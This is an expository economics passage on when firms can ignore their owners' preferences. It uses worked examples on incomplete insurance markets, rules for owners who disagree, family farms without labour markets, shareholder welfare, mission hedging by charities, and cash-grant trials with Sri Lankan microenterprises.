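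When the two interest rates differ, the manager must first find out whether the owner will borrow, lend or do neither, but she often doesn't need to know exactly how patient the owner is. With the numbers above, anyone with a $\beta$ below about 0.67 should sow 25 sacks, and anyone with a $\beta$ above about 3.56 should sow 64. She needs to know the owner's trade-off between this year and next only if the owner's $\beta$ is in between. A bank statement won't always show whether an owner will borrow, because someone with savings today may plan to spend them all and take out a loan next year. For a long project, the manager has to know in which years the owner will be in debt, which depends on when the owner plans to spend.

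If there is a limit on loans, she also needs to know how much the owner has now, what income is coming and when, and how large a reserve the owner wants to keep.

A manager who can't find these things out can still guess, and the harm from guessing depends on the owner's circumstances. Suppose she sows 42.25 sacks for every owner. When the interest rate is 100 per cent on loans and 25 per cent on savings, this is the wrong amount for all three owners in the first table, but the harm to each is equivalent to losing less than 2 per cent of her food in both years. For the owner with 40 sacks now, 75 coming and a borrowing limit of 20, the same guess is as bad as losing a quarter of her food in both years. She would have fewer than 18 sacks to eat this year, instead of the 46 she would have chosen.

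## Models with missing insurance markets and disagreeing owners

Owners who can borrow and lend freely may still disagree about an investment if they can't insure against bad weather. Suppose next year is equally likely to be wet or dry. A sack of wheat delivered only if the year is wet costs 0.4 sacks today, and so does a sack delivered only if it is dry. A sack delivered in either case therefore again costs 0.8.

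A firm can choose one of two projects that cost the same. Project X pays 100 sacks in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, and project Y pays 90 sacks in a dry year and nothing in a wet one. If people trade claims to both wet-year and dry-year sacks, X is worth 40 and Y is worth 36, so every owner should choose X. Even an owner who cares only about dry years can sell X's wet-year sacks for 40 and buy 100 dry-year sacks, ten more than Y would give her.

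### Two owners without insurance

Suppose nobody trades claims on the weather. Owners can still buy and sell a riskless bond, which costs 0.8 and pays one sack next year whatever the weather, but they can't sell the project or anything with the same payoffs. If they could sell shares in X, they could use the proceeds to buy bonds and so turn wet-year sacks into dry-year ones, which would make the market complete.

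A rice grower and a salt maker have the same tastes. Both have the castaways' logarithmic utility and give this year and next equal weight. Each has 80 sacks this year. Rice needs rain, so next year the rice grower will earn 100 sacks from her other work if it is wet and 10 if it is dry. Salt making needs sun, so the salt maker will earn 10 sacks if it is wet and 100 if it is dry. The table shows what the rice grower would eat if she owned the whole firm.

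| Project and market | This year | Next year, if wet | Next year, if dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, with weather claims | 82 | 102.5 | 102.5 |
| Y, with weather claims | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| X, with only the bond | 55.4 | 230.7 | 40.7 |
| Y, with only the bond | 80 | 100 | 100 |

With only the bond, she chooses Y. If she took X, she would save heavily this year in case a dry year followed, but each bond pays the same amount in wet and dry years, so the gap of 190 sacks between them would remain. The salt maker would choose X, which gives him 110 sacks if it is wet and 100 if it is dry. The manager therefore has to know how each owner earns a living. Knowing the owners' tastes would not help her here, because their tastes are identical.

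The rice grower and the salt maker could insure each other if they met and trusted each other to pay. But there are many other risks, and arranging a market for each one is costly. Smith quotes Hirshleifer's 1970 conclusion that there are so many possible states of the world that real markets must be incomplete.

### Why the projects have no single present value

A manager who sees only the bond's price knows that a wet-year sack and a dry-year sack together cost 0.8. If the wet-year sack is worth $w$, the dry-year sack is worth $0.8 - w$, and $w$ could be anything from 0 to 0.8. So X could be worth anything from 0 to 80 sacks, and Y anything from 0 to 72. X is worth more than Y only if $w$ is above about 0.38, and the manager has no price from which she can work out whether it is.

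Each owner has a shadow price for wet-year and dry-year sacks, which is the private value they put on something they can't trade. Suppose the firm hasn't yet chosen a project and both owners have saved as much as they want. The rice grower would then give up about 0.2 sacks today for one more wet-year sack and 0.6 for one more dry-year sack, while the salt maker would give up 0.6 and 0.2. Each pair adds up to 0.8 because both owners can buy the bond. In general, as *Shareholder Unanimity* explains, people who trade the same assets put the same value on anything those assets can reproduce, but may disagree about everything else. The number of shadow prices the assets leave undetermined is the number of possible states minus the number of independent assets, so it is 950 with a thousand states and fifty independent assets. For this reason, Hart and Grossman (1979), in *A Theory of Competitive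 Equilibrium in Stock Market Economies*, called profit maximization "not well-defined" when markets are incomplete.

The castaways' old seed gives the same harvest in any weather, so the bond's price is still enough to value it, and both owners should still sow 64 sacks. Some other decisions can be settled by checking every possible value of $w$. A project that pays 60 sacks in wet weather and 50 in dry weather is worth $40 + 10w$, which is between 40 and 48. Every owner should take it if it costs 30 and refuse it if it costs 50. If it costs 44, the answer depends on the owner. Puu and Ruiz's test for unequal interest rates works in the same way.

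Chambers and Quiggin, in *Separability of Stochastic Production Decisions from Producer Risk Preferences*, looked for general conditions under which a firm can choose its production without regard to its owners' attitudes to risk. The published version, Chambers and Quiggin (2009), gives necessary and sufficient conditions, which cover more than the cases in which traded assets reproduce every possible plan. According to the working paper, whenever separation holds, the rule that a bundle of traded assets is worth the sum of its parts extends to some assets that nobody can reproduce exactly by trading. So a manager can do without complete markets, but she still needs something that works like a price for the payoffs she is comparing.

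### Conditions under which owners agree

A new project satisfies spanning if some mix of traded assets reproduces its payoffs. The castaways' manager relied on this condition when she priced rain and drought sacks from a guaranteed sack and a share. If the rice grower and the salt maker could trade a similar share, their manager could value X and Y in the same way, and both owners would want whichever was worth more. Ekern and Wilson (1974), in *On the Theory of the Firm in an Economy with Incomplete Markets*, put the condition in terms of the whole economy. If a decision doesn't change the set of returns that investors can obtain, all shareholders agree on whether it is desirable.

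A firm's own shares may be the only asset whose payoff depends on the weather. If the firm switches to a crop that yields the same in any weather, its shares will pay the same in any weather too, as a bond does, and its owners will lose their only insurance. *Shareholder Unanimity* therefore distinguishes two versions of spanning. The weaker version counts the firm's own shares among the traded assets, so one can check the condition only after the firm has chosen its plan. The stronger version requires the other assets to be enough without those shares.

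In Peter Diamond's 1967 model, owners agree because the firm can change how much it produces but not the proportions between its output in different states. The castaways' new seed fits this description, since sowing $I$ sacks yields $40\sqrt{I}$ sacks if it is wet and $10\sqrt{I}$ if it is dry, always four to one. Suppose a bundle of four wet-year sacks and one dry-year sack costs 2 sacks today. The harvest is $10\sqrt{I}$ bundles, worth $20\sqrt{I}$ sacks today, so every owner should want to sow 100 sacks. They don't need to know the separate prices of wet-year and dry-year sacks. But if the firm could also dig an irrigation channel that raised only the dry-year harvest, the bundle's price would not be enough to value the extra sacks, and the rice grower and the salt maker could disagree about digging it.

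Shareholders also agree under Ekern and Wilson's other condition, which is that they care only about the mean and variance of their portfolios' returns. They then all hold risky assets in the same proportions and differ only in how much they hold, so they value an extra wet-year sack alike. *Shareholder Unanimity* also requires that a riskless bond exist and that traded assets be able to reproduce each owner's other income. The second requirement excludes the rice grower, whose earnings depend on the weather when no traded asset does. Most people's wages would probably fail it too, since few workers can trade an asset that pays out when their own job disappears.

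### Rules for owners who disagree

When none of these conditions holds, the manager needs a rule for weighing the owners' private values against each other. Jacques Drèze proposed one in 1974. The firm values a plan by averaging its worth to each owner, in proportion to the shares they hold, and chooses the plan with the highest average. With two kinds of weather, the value of a plan is

$$V = \sum_i \theta_i\,(w_i\,y_{\text{wet}} + d_i\,y_{\text{dry}}),$$

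where $\theta_i$ is owner $i$'s fraction of the shares, $w_i$ and $d_i$ are what she would pay today for a wet-year and a dry-year sack, and $y_{\text{wet}}$ and $y_{\text{dry}}$ are the plan's payoffs.

Suppose X and Y are scaled down so that X pays 1 sack if it is wet and Y pays 0.9 if it is dry. The choice between them then hardly changes the owners' private values. If the rice grower holds 60 per cent of the shares, the average value of a wet-year sack is $0.6 \times 0.2 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 0.36$ and that of a dry-year sack is 0.44. X is worth 0.36 and Y is worth 0.396, so under Drèze's rule the firm should choose Y. Choosing Y over X makes the rice grower better off by 0.204 sacks and the salt maker worse off by 0.168. She could pay him 0.18 and both would gain. Without the payment he would object, so the rule produces agreement only when the winners compensate the losers. If the salt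 maker held the 60 per cent, the firm should choose X.

Hart and Grossman weight owners by the shares they held before the market opened, whereas Drèze weights them by the shares they hold after trading. The two rules can conflict. If the rice grower starts with 60 per cent and sells a third of her shares to the salt maker, Hart and Grossman's rule selects Y and Drèze's selects X.

Neither rule restores separation, because the manager has to know what each owner would pay for income in each state. The owners also have a reason to mislead her. The salt maker could get X by claiming he would pay 0.7 for a wet-year sack and only 0.1 for a dry-year one. For a large project, she needs the values the owners would have once it was under way, which are harder to find out than their current values.

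*Shareholder Unanimity* lists further problems with Drèze's rule. In some economies no plan satisfies the rule, because the firm's choice changes which assets are traded, and this changes the values on which the choice was based. In an example from 2002, only one outcome satisfies the rule, yet a planner limited to the same financial markets could make everyone better off.

Hart and Grossman's rule depends on what they call competitive perceptions, meaning that each owner expects the market to price a new plan at her own private value. In the example above, the rice grower expects the small version of Y to sell for 0.54 and the salt maker expects 0.18, so at least one of them is wrong. In *Ownership structure and control in incomplete market economies with transferable utility*, Dierker and Dierker (2012) constructed a case in which the original owners follow this rule, although all of them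 would be better off with a different plan and suitable payments to one another. Dierker and Dierker define the firm's objective as the total utility of whoever controls it, so a manager can't state her goal until she knows who is in the controlling group.

Under a third rule, from the economist Louis Makowski, a firm chooses among plans by the highest value that anyone places on each. According to the survey, there is almost never an equilibrium in which firms follow this rule without spanning.

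### When markets cover only some of the risks

A farmer who knows how much he will harvest, but not what it will sell for, can fix the price by selling in advance. *On Separation Results in Forward and Futures Markets* (Chambers and Quiggin, 1992) summarizes earlier research showing that his output then depends only on the futures price, not on his attitude to risk. A cautious farmer and a risk-taking one with the same land would grow the same amount and differ only in how much they sold in advance. When the size of the harvest is also uncertain, the futures market covers only the price risk.

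Smith shows how much separation still holds in that case. His farmer spends $130 on planting a new seed. One period later he gets an early sign of how well the seed is doing, and a period after that he harvests and sells the crop at $15 or $10 a bushel. A forward contract to buy at $13 gains $2 a bushel at the high price and loses $3 at the low one. The contract costs nothing to enter, so the market weights must be 0.6 for the high price and 0.4 for the low one.

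The method deals with the harvest risk first. If the early sign is good and the price is high, the farmer has a 43 per cent chance of earning $255 and a 57 per cent chance of earning $180, an average of about $212. Smith assumes the farmer has a risk tolerance of $40, which means roughly that he would barely be willing to accept an even chance of winning $40 or losing $20. He would therefore exchange the harvest gamble for a certain $198.11. At the low price, the equivalent certain amount is $128.55.

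The price risk comes next, and for this Smith uses the market's weights. He discounts at 4 per cent interest and subtracts $5 of further costs, so with a good early sign the crop is worth

$$\frac{0.6 \times 198.11 + 0.4 \times 128.55}{1.04} - 5 = 158.73.$$

With a bad sign, it is worth $136.81. If we treat the early sign as another gamble and subtract the cost of planting, the whole project is worth $15.66.

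The farmer thinks the high price has only a 47 per cent chance. As with the castaways' opinions about the weather, this doesn't affect the calculation, and neither do his wealth and impatience. A manager needs to know only how much risk the farmer tolerates and how likely the farmer thinks each harvest is.

This is exactly right only if the farmer's willingness to take a given gamble doesn't change with his wealth. Smith acknowledges that economists usually expect people to tolerate more risk as they grow richer. If the farmer's tolerance varies but stays between two known limits, the project's true value lies between the values calculated at those limits. With Smith's numbers, a tolerance of $20 gives a value of about $10, and a tolerance of $80 gives about $20. A manager who knew only that the farmer's tolerance was between $20 and $80 could still tell him to plant, but she couldn't say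 whether planting was better than another project worth $15.

These limits don't make the method valid when its other assumptions fail. Smith assumes, for example, that the farmer's consumption can fall below zero in bad years. If the model rules that out, the project's value may depend on how the farmer invests his other money and what he expects prices to do. Even this partial separation may therefore fail for an owner close to hunger.

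For several owners, the manager would have to ask each one about risk tolerance and the likely harvest, and then combine the answers. Smith considers this impractical for a large public company, but he also thinks it may be unnecessary. When many owners share a risk, their tolerances add up, so the company should be almost indifferent to any risk that isn't very large, apart from the risks that markets already price. He also expects most shareholders to defer to the managers' estimates of the probabilities. This helps a manager whose owners each bear a small part of the risk, but not one who invests most of a single person's wealth.

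### Firms large enough to change prices

Owners can disagree even when they can insure against everything. Suppose people trade both weather claims, and the rice grower owns a tenth of a much larger firm. The firm's version of X pays 1,000 sacks if the year is wet, and its version of Y pays 900 if the year is dry. If the firm chooses X, each kind of sack costs 0.4, and her wealth is 164 sacks, as before. If it chooses Y, wet-year sacks become scarce, so suppose their price rises to 0.55 and the price of dry-year sacks falls to 0.25.

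With Y, the firm is worth 225 sacks instead of 400, so her tenth is worth 17.5 sacks less. But her own wet-year earnings are worth 15 sacks more, and the dry-year sacks she wants to buy are much cheaper. She can now eat 80 sacks this year and, next year, 72.7 if it is wet or 160 if it is dry. She slightly prefers this to what she would have had with X, which is 82 sacks this year and 102.5 next year, wet or dry. A salt maker who also owned a tenth of the firm would be far worse off with Y.

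Spanning alone therefore doesn't ensure that owners agree when they trade with one another. In a later article, Grossman and Stiglitz show that owners agree if there is spanning and firms act as price-takers. Radner (1974), in *A Note on Unanimity of Stockholders' Preferences among Alternative Production Plans*, had extended Ekern and Wilson's result to owners who haven't yet traded, but *Shareholder Unanimity* follows Grossman and Stiglitz in objecting that he assumes fixed prices without saying so. The survey credits Harry DeAngelo (1981) with identifying a case in which every original owner wants the same plan. The other traded assets must span everything the firm can do, and the firm must have constant returns to scale, meaning that doubling its inputs doubles its output. Competition then keeps prices where they are, because at any other price firms would want to expand without limit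 or close down.

In another of the survey's examples, owners care only about mean and variance, and all the markets they need are open. Once they have traded their shares, none of them wants to change the firm's plan. Before trading, they agree only if the output is riskless or if each of them already holds exactly the shares she wants to keep. Otherwise, owners who are about to sell benefit from a plan that raises the share price, while those who are about to buy benefit from a low price. An owner's preferred plan can therefore depend on how long she will keep her shares as well as on what she wants to consume. The survey recommends future research on owners and firms with different lifespans, about which economists have worked out very little.

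Hart finds that if every firm in an economy is tiny, shareholders all want their firm to have the highest market value, with or without spanning. But without spanning they have to guess how the market would price a plan that nobody has tried, so the rice grower may believe that Y would raise the share price while the salt maker believes that X would. According to the survey, Hart's result also requires that each plan lead to only one possible set of market prices, which economists can guarantee for only a few kinds of preferences.

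Owners can also disagree because some of them buy what the firm sells. According to *On the Social Optimality of the Value Maximization Criterion* (1980), the usual argument for value maximization requires that the firm not affect the prices of what its owners consume. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $20 a unit and sells $100 - p$ units at a price of $p$ dollars. It earns the most, $1,600, by selling 40 units at $60 each. An owner with a tenth of the shares who also buys a tenth of the output receives $160 and buys four units. If the firm charged $20 instead, she would lose the $160 but save the same amount on those four units, and she could buy four more for less than they are worth to her. She therefore wants the firm to charge $20 and make no profit, while an owner who never buys the product wants it to charge $60.

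A firm's owners can also disagree because some of them own shares in its competitors. Suppose two firms in the same market each make 20 units, so that the price is $60 and each earns $800. If the first firm makes 30 units instead, the price falls to $50, its profit rises to $900, and its rival's profit falls to $600. Someone who owns shares only in the first firm would want it to expand, but someone who owns a tenth of both firms would not, because her income would fall from $160 to $150. Investors who spread their money across a whole industry to reduce risk are in her position, so they have a reason to dislike competition among its firms.

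Azar and Vives (2018) conclude that under imperfect competition, the Fisher separation theorem doesn't apply and firms have no simple objective. This can matter even for a firm that is small compared with the whole economy. They point out that General Motors and Walmart have never employed more than 1 per cent of American workers, but may still be important employers in particular places. A shareholder who lives in one of those places and works for the company may prefer higher wages to higher profits.

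## Models with goods that cannot be bought or sold

The owners of a family farm usually also work on it, so they have to decide both how much work the farm should get and how much they want to rest. *Agricultural Household Models* (Singh, Squire and Strauss, 1986) explains when a family can run its farm without considering how much it wants to rest.

Suppose a field yields $20\sqrt{L}$ sacks when people work on it for $L$ days, and anyone can buy or sell a day's labour for two sacks. A family has $T$ days in all. It consumes $c$ sacks and rests for $\ell$ days, so its budget is

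$$c + 2\ell = 2T + (20\sqrt{L} - 2L).$$

The right side is the family's full income, the value of all its days at the market wage plus the farm's profit. The problem has the same form as Crusoe's, with the wage in place of the interest rate. The amount of farm work, $L$, affects only the profit. An extra day's work adds $10/\sqrt{L}$ sacks, which equals the daily wage when $L$ is 25, so the farm should use 25 days' work however much the family likes to rest.

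Now compare a small family that can work for 9 days with a large one that can work for 36.

| | Small family | Large family |
|---|---|---|
| Days it can work | 9 | 36 |
| **Work on its farm, with a labour market** | **25 days** | **25 days** |
| Hires or sells | Hires 16 days | Sells 11 days |
| Income | 68 sacks | 122 sacks |
| **Work on its farm, without a labour market** | **9 days** | **36 days** |
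| Income | 60 sacks | 120 sacks |
| Shadow wage | 3.33 sacks | 1.67 sacks |

Without a labour market, a farm's production depends on who lives in the household. The shadow wage is what one more day's work would add to the harvest. As with a shadow interest rate, a manager could calculate it only by learning about the owners, in this case how much the family is able and willing to work.

Differences in taste have the same effect as differences in size. Suppose two families each have 45 days and utility $\ln c + \gamma \ln \ell$, where $\gamma$ is the weight on rest. Without a labour market, the family with $\gamma = 2$ works 9 days and the family with $\gamma = 1/8$ works 36. The Russian economist Alexander Chayanov described farms like these in 1925. He saw that peasant families hired almost nobody, and concluded that they weighed extra consumption against lost rest instead of maximizing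 profit.

Such families may also fail to produce more when the crop's price rises. If the crop doubles in value while the money wage stays the same, a farm that can hire labour should expand from 25 days' work to 100. The two families with 45 days each wouldn't work any more, because they would use their higher income to keep as much time for rest as before. Singh and colleagues point out that with other tastes, a family may even produce less when the price rises.

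A reader of Henderson's Econlib post objected that, by the theorem, a farmer should work every day until he is 70 and then sell up, rich but worn out and friendless. But if the farmer can hire labour, the theorem implies only that his farm should get 25 days' work, which he can pay someone else to do while he sees his friends. The objection is much stronger if he can't hire anyone, because a bigger harvest then takes up time that he can't buy back.

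A labour market can also exist but work badly. Suppose supervision raises the cost of a hired day to 2.5 sacks, and travel reduces the earnings from a day's outside work to 1.25 sacks. The small family then hires enough labour to give its farm 16 days, and the large family works all 36 of its days on its own farm. This is the same problem as different interest rates for borrowers and lenders.

### When one missing market does no harm

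The families in the table couldn't rent land either, but separation still held because they could hire labour. It also holds if they can rent land but not hire labour. Suppose anyone can rent a plot like theirs for 50 sacks, and doubling both the land and the work doubles the harvest. With $A$ plots and $L$ days' work, the harvest is $20\sqrt{AL}$. An extra plot adds $10\sqrt{L/A}$ sacks, which equals the rent when each plot gets 25 days' work.

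The small family farms 0.36 of its plot and lets out the rest for 32 sacks. It harvests 36 sacks, for an income of 68. The large family rents an extra 0.44 of a plot for 22 sacks and harvests 144, for an income of 122. These are the same incomes as with a labour market, and the land again gets 25 days' work per plot whoever owns it. Carter and Yao consider a similar situation in their 2002 paper, *Local versus Global Separability in Agricultural Household Models*. According to *Testing for Separation in Household models*, they studied rural China when land markets were slowly opening and it was reasonable to assume there was no market for wage labour.

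Under Singh and colleagues' stricter rule, a single missing market ends separation if the family both produces and consumes the good. Labour is such a good, because the family supplies it and consumes what is left as rest. A missing market does not end separation if the family only consumes the good or only produces it. For example, a family may want more sugar than its ration allows, but this doesn't affect how much work its field should get. The two results are compatible because Singh and colleagues treat each family's land as fixed, whereas here land can move to the workers.

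If families can trade neither land nor labour, the small family's field gets 9 days' work and the large family's gets 36. A second missing market can also make an existing one useless. Singh and colleagues give the example of places where nobody rents out draft animals. A family without oxen may be unable to farm extra land there, even if a neighbour offers it. Similarly, a family that can't borrow may be unable to pay wages before the harvest. Two missing markets are harmless only if a family can get round both, or if at least one has nothing to do with production.

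### Owners who care how the money is made

Families also produce things that nobody trades, such as well-raised children and a well-kept house. This needn't change how much work the farm should get. If a mother can hire someone to work in the field while she looks after her children, the field should still get 25 days' work. But if she values having the whole family work the land together, the same decision determines both the harvest and something she can't buy, so she can no longer choose the amount of farm work by profit alone.

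Ramon Lopez's chapter in the book by Singh and colleagues allows for people who would rather work for themselves than for others. Suppose the large family can again earn two sacks a day elsewhere, but would give up 0.4 sacks a day to avoid having a boss. A day of outside work is then worth 1.6 sacks to them, less than the 1.67 that their last day at home adds to the harvest. They work all 36 days on the farm and end up with 120 sacks instead of 122. A manager who sent them out to work for the extra two sacks would make them worse off.

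Shareholders may also care about the harm their companies do. Hart and Zingales (2017), in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*, point out that people who pay extra for an electric car or free-range chicken are unlikely to stop caring about pollution or animals when they buy shares. They argue that a company that maximizes its market value may fail these owners when it does harm that they can't undo as cheaply as the company could have avoided it.

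Suppose a project earns 100 and does harm that one owner values at 150. She can avoid the harm by refusing the project, but she then gives up the 100. Whether she should refuse depends on what it would cost to repair the harm afterwards.

| Cost of repair | Owner who values the harm at 150 | Owner who doesn't mind the harm |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | Accepts, repairs the harm and gains 40 | Accepts and gains 100 |
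| 120 | Refuses | Accepts and gains 100 |
| 200 | Refuses | Accepts and gains 100 |

If repair costs less than 100, both owners should accept, and the manager doesn't need to know which of them she works for. Like land rental on the farms, repair gives an owner another way to get what she can't buy directly. If repair costs more than 100, the manager has to know whether the owner's shadow price for the harm is above or below 100.

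Hart and Zingales think that harm is often expensive to undo. They doubt that an owner could always use the profits from an oil-drilling project to pay for another project that reverses the damage. Their main example is Walmart's sale of high-capacity magazines, the kind used in mass shootings. A shareholder who spent her dividends on gun control would probably achieve less than the company could by not selling the magazines. No amount of money could reverse some losses, including human extinction.

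In their model, a company chooses between a clean and a dirty way of working. The dirty way earns more but does damage $d$ to other people. A shareholder puts a weight $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, on that damage, and votes for the clean way if

$$\lambda > \frac{\pi_{\text{dirty}} - \pi_{\text{clean}}}{d},$$

where $\pi$ is the company's profit. If the dirty way earns $150 and does $60 of damage while the clean way earns $100, she votes for the clean way only if $\lambda$ is above 5/6. The number of shares she owns doesn't matter, because it affects both sides of the comparison equally. Charity is a special case. A company that gives away $50 to prevent $50 of damage does nothing that its shareholders couldn't do themselves. The right-hand side is then 1, so nobody votes for the gift. On this point Hart and Zingales agree with O'Leary, who wanted to choose his own charities.

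An owner's answer may also depend on whether refusing would prevent the harm. Suppose a rival would take on the project and do the same harm if she refused. An owner who objects to the harm itself would lose 100 by refusing and prevent nothing, but an owner who objects to being responsible for it might still refuse. Hart and Zingales raise this question about companies with dirty competitors and leave it open. A manager would have to know which objection the owner has.

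A market in the harm would remove the disagreement between the two owners in the table. When repair costs 200, the concerned owner could offer the other owner 120 to drop the project, and both would gain. Both would then want the project dropped, whoever owned it. In practice, harm often affects thousands of people, each of whom would prefer the others to pay.

Takeovers can prevent even a united group of shareholders from getting what they want. Suppose a clean company is worth $100 million and would be worth $150 million if it were dirty. A bidder offers to buy all the shares for $120 million, and says that once he has control he will force out any remaining shareholders at a lower price. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision won't determine the outcome, so she sells, even if she would have voted against the bid. A buyer who wanted to turn a dirty company into a clean one would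 pay $150 million for a company that would then be worth $100 million. Hart and Zingales call the result an "amoral drift". They think American law has weakened this drift by making such two-price offers difficult and by allowing defences that in effect force a bidder to win a shareholder vote. They also acknowledge that the drift depends on how shareholders think about responsibility, since people who refused to take part in a harmful sale even when their own shares made no difference could block the bid.

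### The case for maximizing value anyway

The best-known argument for value maximization is Milton Friedman's 1970 article in the *New York Times Magazine*. He argued that executives work for the owners and should do what they want, which is generally to make as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. Owners can then spend the money on causes they care about, and governments can deal with pollution and other harm to outsiders.

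Hart and Zingales agree that value maximization would be the right rule if governments made companies pay for all the harm they did. But they don't expect governments to do this. Some harm, such as a failure to treat workers with dignity, is hard to describe in a regulation. In the United States, the Supreme Court's reading of the Constitution also makes some laws on guns and corporate political spending very difficult to pass.

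A harder objection to answer is that managers with many aims are difficult to hold to any of them. An executive who misses his profit target can claim that he was protecting the environment, and one who wants to support a favourite cause can claim that the shareholders share his values. Hart and Zingales doubt that a mission statement would help much, because courts already give boards wide discretion even when value is the only aim, and shareholder welfare is harder to measure. Appointing a board of like-minded people and protecting it from removal would also protect incompetent managers.

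Hart and Zingales propose that shareholders vote on the broad outlines of company policy. According to Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn’t Maximize Only Profits*, this would limit self-interested managers, who could no longer choose a social aim by themselves. Shareholders who cared only about profit would reject any proposal that reduced it. Hart and Zingales think that online polls would be cheap, and that investors who didn't want to study every question could buy a fund that votes according to a stated policy. But voting doesn't always combine people's preferences well, as Arrow's theorem suggests. They concede that if shareholders disagree enough, value maximization might still be the best rule.

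Voting may well give shareholders more of what they want, but it doesn't restore separation, because the manager still learns the owners' preferences by asking them. Voting also requires owners to already know what they want. A manager who can't ask could still accept profitable projects whose harm is cheap to repair, and delay the others if little would be lost by waiting.

### Charities that need more money when a company does well

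Charities often own shares in companies whose activities they oppose. Many ignore the conflict and invest for the highest return, while others sell the shares. Campaigners have repeatedly demanded that universities sell. *Divesting University Endowments* (Schanzenbach and Sitkoff, 2026) reports that university leaders have largely resisted demands to divest from Israel, citing their legal duties as trustees, institutional neutrality, or both.

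Roth Tran (2019), in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?*, suggests that some charities should buy more of the shares they object to, a strategy she calls "mission hedging". Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend next year to help people in one city stop smoking. The number of smokers in the city is equally likely to rise to 200,000 or fall to 100,000. If the foundation spends $a$ million dollars, a fraction $\sqrt{a}/10$ of the smokers quit. Tobacco shares double in value if smoking rises and become worthless if it falls, while cash keeps its value.

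| | If smoking rises | If smoking falls | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smokers before the foundation acts | 200,000 | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Smokers left, with $10 million in cash | 137,000 | 68,000 | 103,000 |
| Smokers left, with $6 million in tobacco shares and $4 million in cash | 120,000 | 80,000 | 100,000 |

The shares leave the foundation's average budget unchanged but give it $16 million when there are many smokers to help and $4 million when there are few, so it helps more people.

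In the working-paper version, Roth Tran (2017) derives a general rule. Let $a_0$ be the endowment, $r_j$ and $r_k$ the returns on two assets, and $U_A$ the good that an extra dollar would do for the charity's mission. Moving a little money from asset $k$ to asset $j$ changes the charity's expected utility at the rate

$$a_0\,E[U_A]\,E[r_j - r_k] + a_0\,\mathrm{Cov}(U_A,\, r_j - r_k).$$

The left term favours the asset with the higher average return, and the right term favours the one that does better when an extra dollar would do more good. An investor who cares only about money would diversify to try to remove the risks specific to tobacco companies, but the foundation may want to keep them.

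Roth Tran weighs this gain against several possible drawbacks. Buying a company's shares might help it expand, but in one model she cites, at least 20 per cent of a polluting company's investors must be environmentally minded before it cleans up. A single foundation is therefore unlikely to make much difference. Donors might object, although 64 per cent of American private foundations received no donations in 2011. Trustees may also find the investment distasteful. The American Economic Association's *Mission insurance* (2019) gives the example of an anti-tobacco group whose founder's parents died of lung cancer. It also quotes Roth Tran as saying that she isn't against divestment in general. A university, for instance, usually has no mission that becomes more urgent when oil companies prosper.

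Mission hedging is consistent with Fisher's theorem, which concerns what a firm should produce, not which shares an owner should hold. But it affects how a manager should store wealth that an owner will need later. If the foundation could insure itself against a rise in smoking, it could hold any shares it liked and buy the insurance separately. Without such insurance, the best assets depend on what the money is for. Roth Tran notes that a charity which trains unemployed people may need more money in a recession, and so may prefer assets that hold up when the stock market falls. A charity that protects open land may need more in a boom, when developers build quickly, so it may prefer assets that rise with the market. A manager who invests a new charity's endowment before the trustees have agreed on its mission can't tell which of these assets to buy.

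## Experiments that gave owners cash or insurance

Researchers can test separation by giving business owners money and seeing how they use it. A lottery decides who gets the gift, so owners with more talent or better luck in business are no more likely than others to receive it. If markets are complete and frictionless, the gift makes an owner richer but doesn't make any new investment worthwhile, because she could already have borrowed for every project worth doing. The patient castaway with 100 sacks would sow 64 of them with or without a gift of 20 more. With the gift, she would eat 10 more sacks this year and 12.5 more next year.

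Cash and insurance relieve different problems, so the kind of gift matters. Suppose the patient owner sows the castaways' new seed, which yields $40\sqrt{I}$ sacks in a wet year and $10\sqrt{I}$ in a dry one. As before, the two kinds of year are equally likely, and a claim to one sack in either kind of year costs 0.4 sacks now. We give her either 20 sacks now or a policy that pays 50 sacks if the year is dry. At that price the policy is also worth 20 sacks, but she can't sell it.

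| Sacks of seed sown | No gift | Gift of cash | Gift of insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, frictionless markets | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| She can insure, but can borrow only 20 sacks | 44 | 51 | 40 |
| She can borrow, but can't buy insurance | 38 | 41 | 48 |

If a farm owner faces a borrowing limit, giving her cash lets her sow more, but giving her insurance makes her sow less. The insurance makes her richer next year, so she wants to eat more now, and she can only do that by holding back seed. If the problem is instead that she can't buy insurance, giving her insurance increases sowing the most, but cash also increases it a little because a richer owner can better withstand a bad harvest. A trial that gives only cash can therefore show that separation fails, but not whether the cause is a borrowing limit or a missing insurance market.

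### Small shops and workshops in Sri Lanka

De Mel, McKenzie and Woodruff (2008) were among the first to run such a trial with businesses, in *Returns to Capital in Microenterprises*. From 2005 to 2007 they surveyed 408 firms in southern Sri Lanka every three months. The owners ran small groceries, sewed clothes, made lace or repaired bicycles. None had paid employees, and the median owner had about $180 invested, not counting land and buildings. Just over half of the owners won a prize of about $100 or $200. Half of the winners received cash, and the others chose equipment or stock, which the researchers bought for them.

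Winners could spend the cash on anything they liked. They reported putting 58 per cent into the business, saving 12 per cent and spending 5 per cent on household consumption. Across cash and equipment prizes, a firm's capital was about 91 cents higher for every dollar given. If separation held, the prizes would not raise capital for long, even for owners who received equipment, because they could sell it or buy less stock later.

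Monthly profits rose by about 5.4 per cent of the prize, and the gain was nearly as large in the second year. Some of the gain came from extra work, because owners who won the smaller prizes worked four to six hours a week longer. After subtracting the value of the owner's time, de Mel and colleagues put the return on the extra capital at 4.6 to 5.3 per cent a month, or roughly 60 per cent a year. Lenders charged 12 to 20 per cent a year after inflation. An owner who could borrow freely at those rates would have expanded until her return fell to match them.

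The estimated return is much less certain than the increase in capital. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the 5.3 per cent estimate is about 0.8 to 9.8 per cent a month, and the low end is only 10 per cent a year. Owners who won nothing also dropped out of the survey more often than winners. Depending on which owners left, the return could be as low as 2.6 per cent a month or as high as 6.7. So the trial is good evidence that owners invest a windfall, but weaker evidence that their returns were above the market rate.

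To find out why owners had invested too little before, de Mel and colleagues looked at who gained most from the prize. If the problem was credit, the prize should have helped poorer households and abler owners more, since an abler owner can use more capital and so runs short of it sooner. In the data, owners with more schooling or a better memory for numbers did gain more, and owners with more household possessions gained less. If the problem was risk, the prize should have helped cautious owners and those with uncertain sales more. The data did not show this pattern, and how cautiously an owner played a lottery game for real money made no clear difference.

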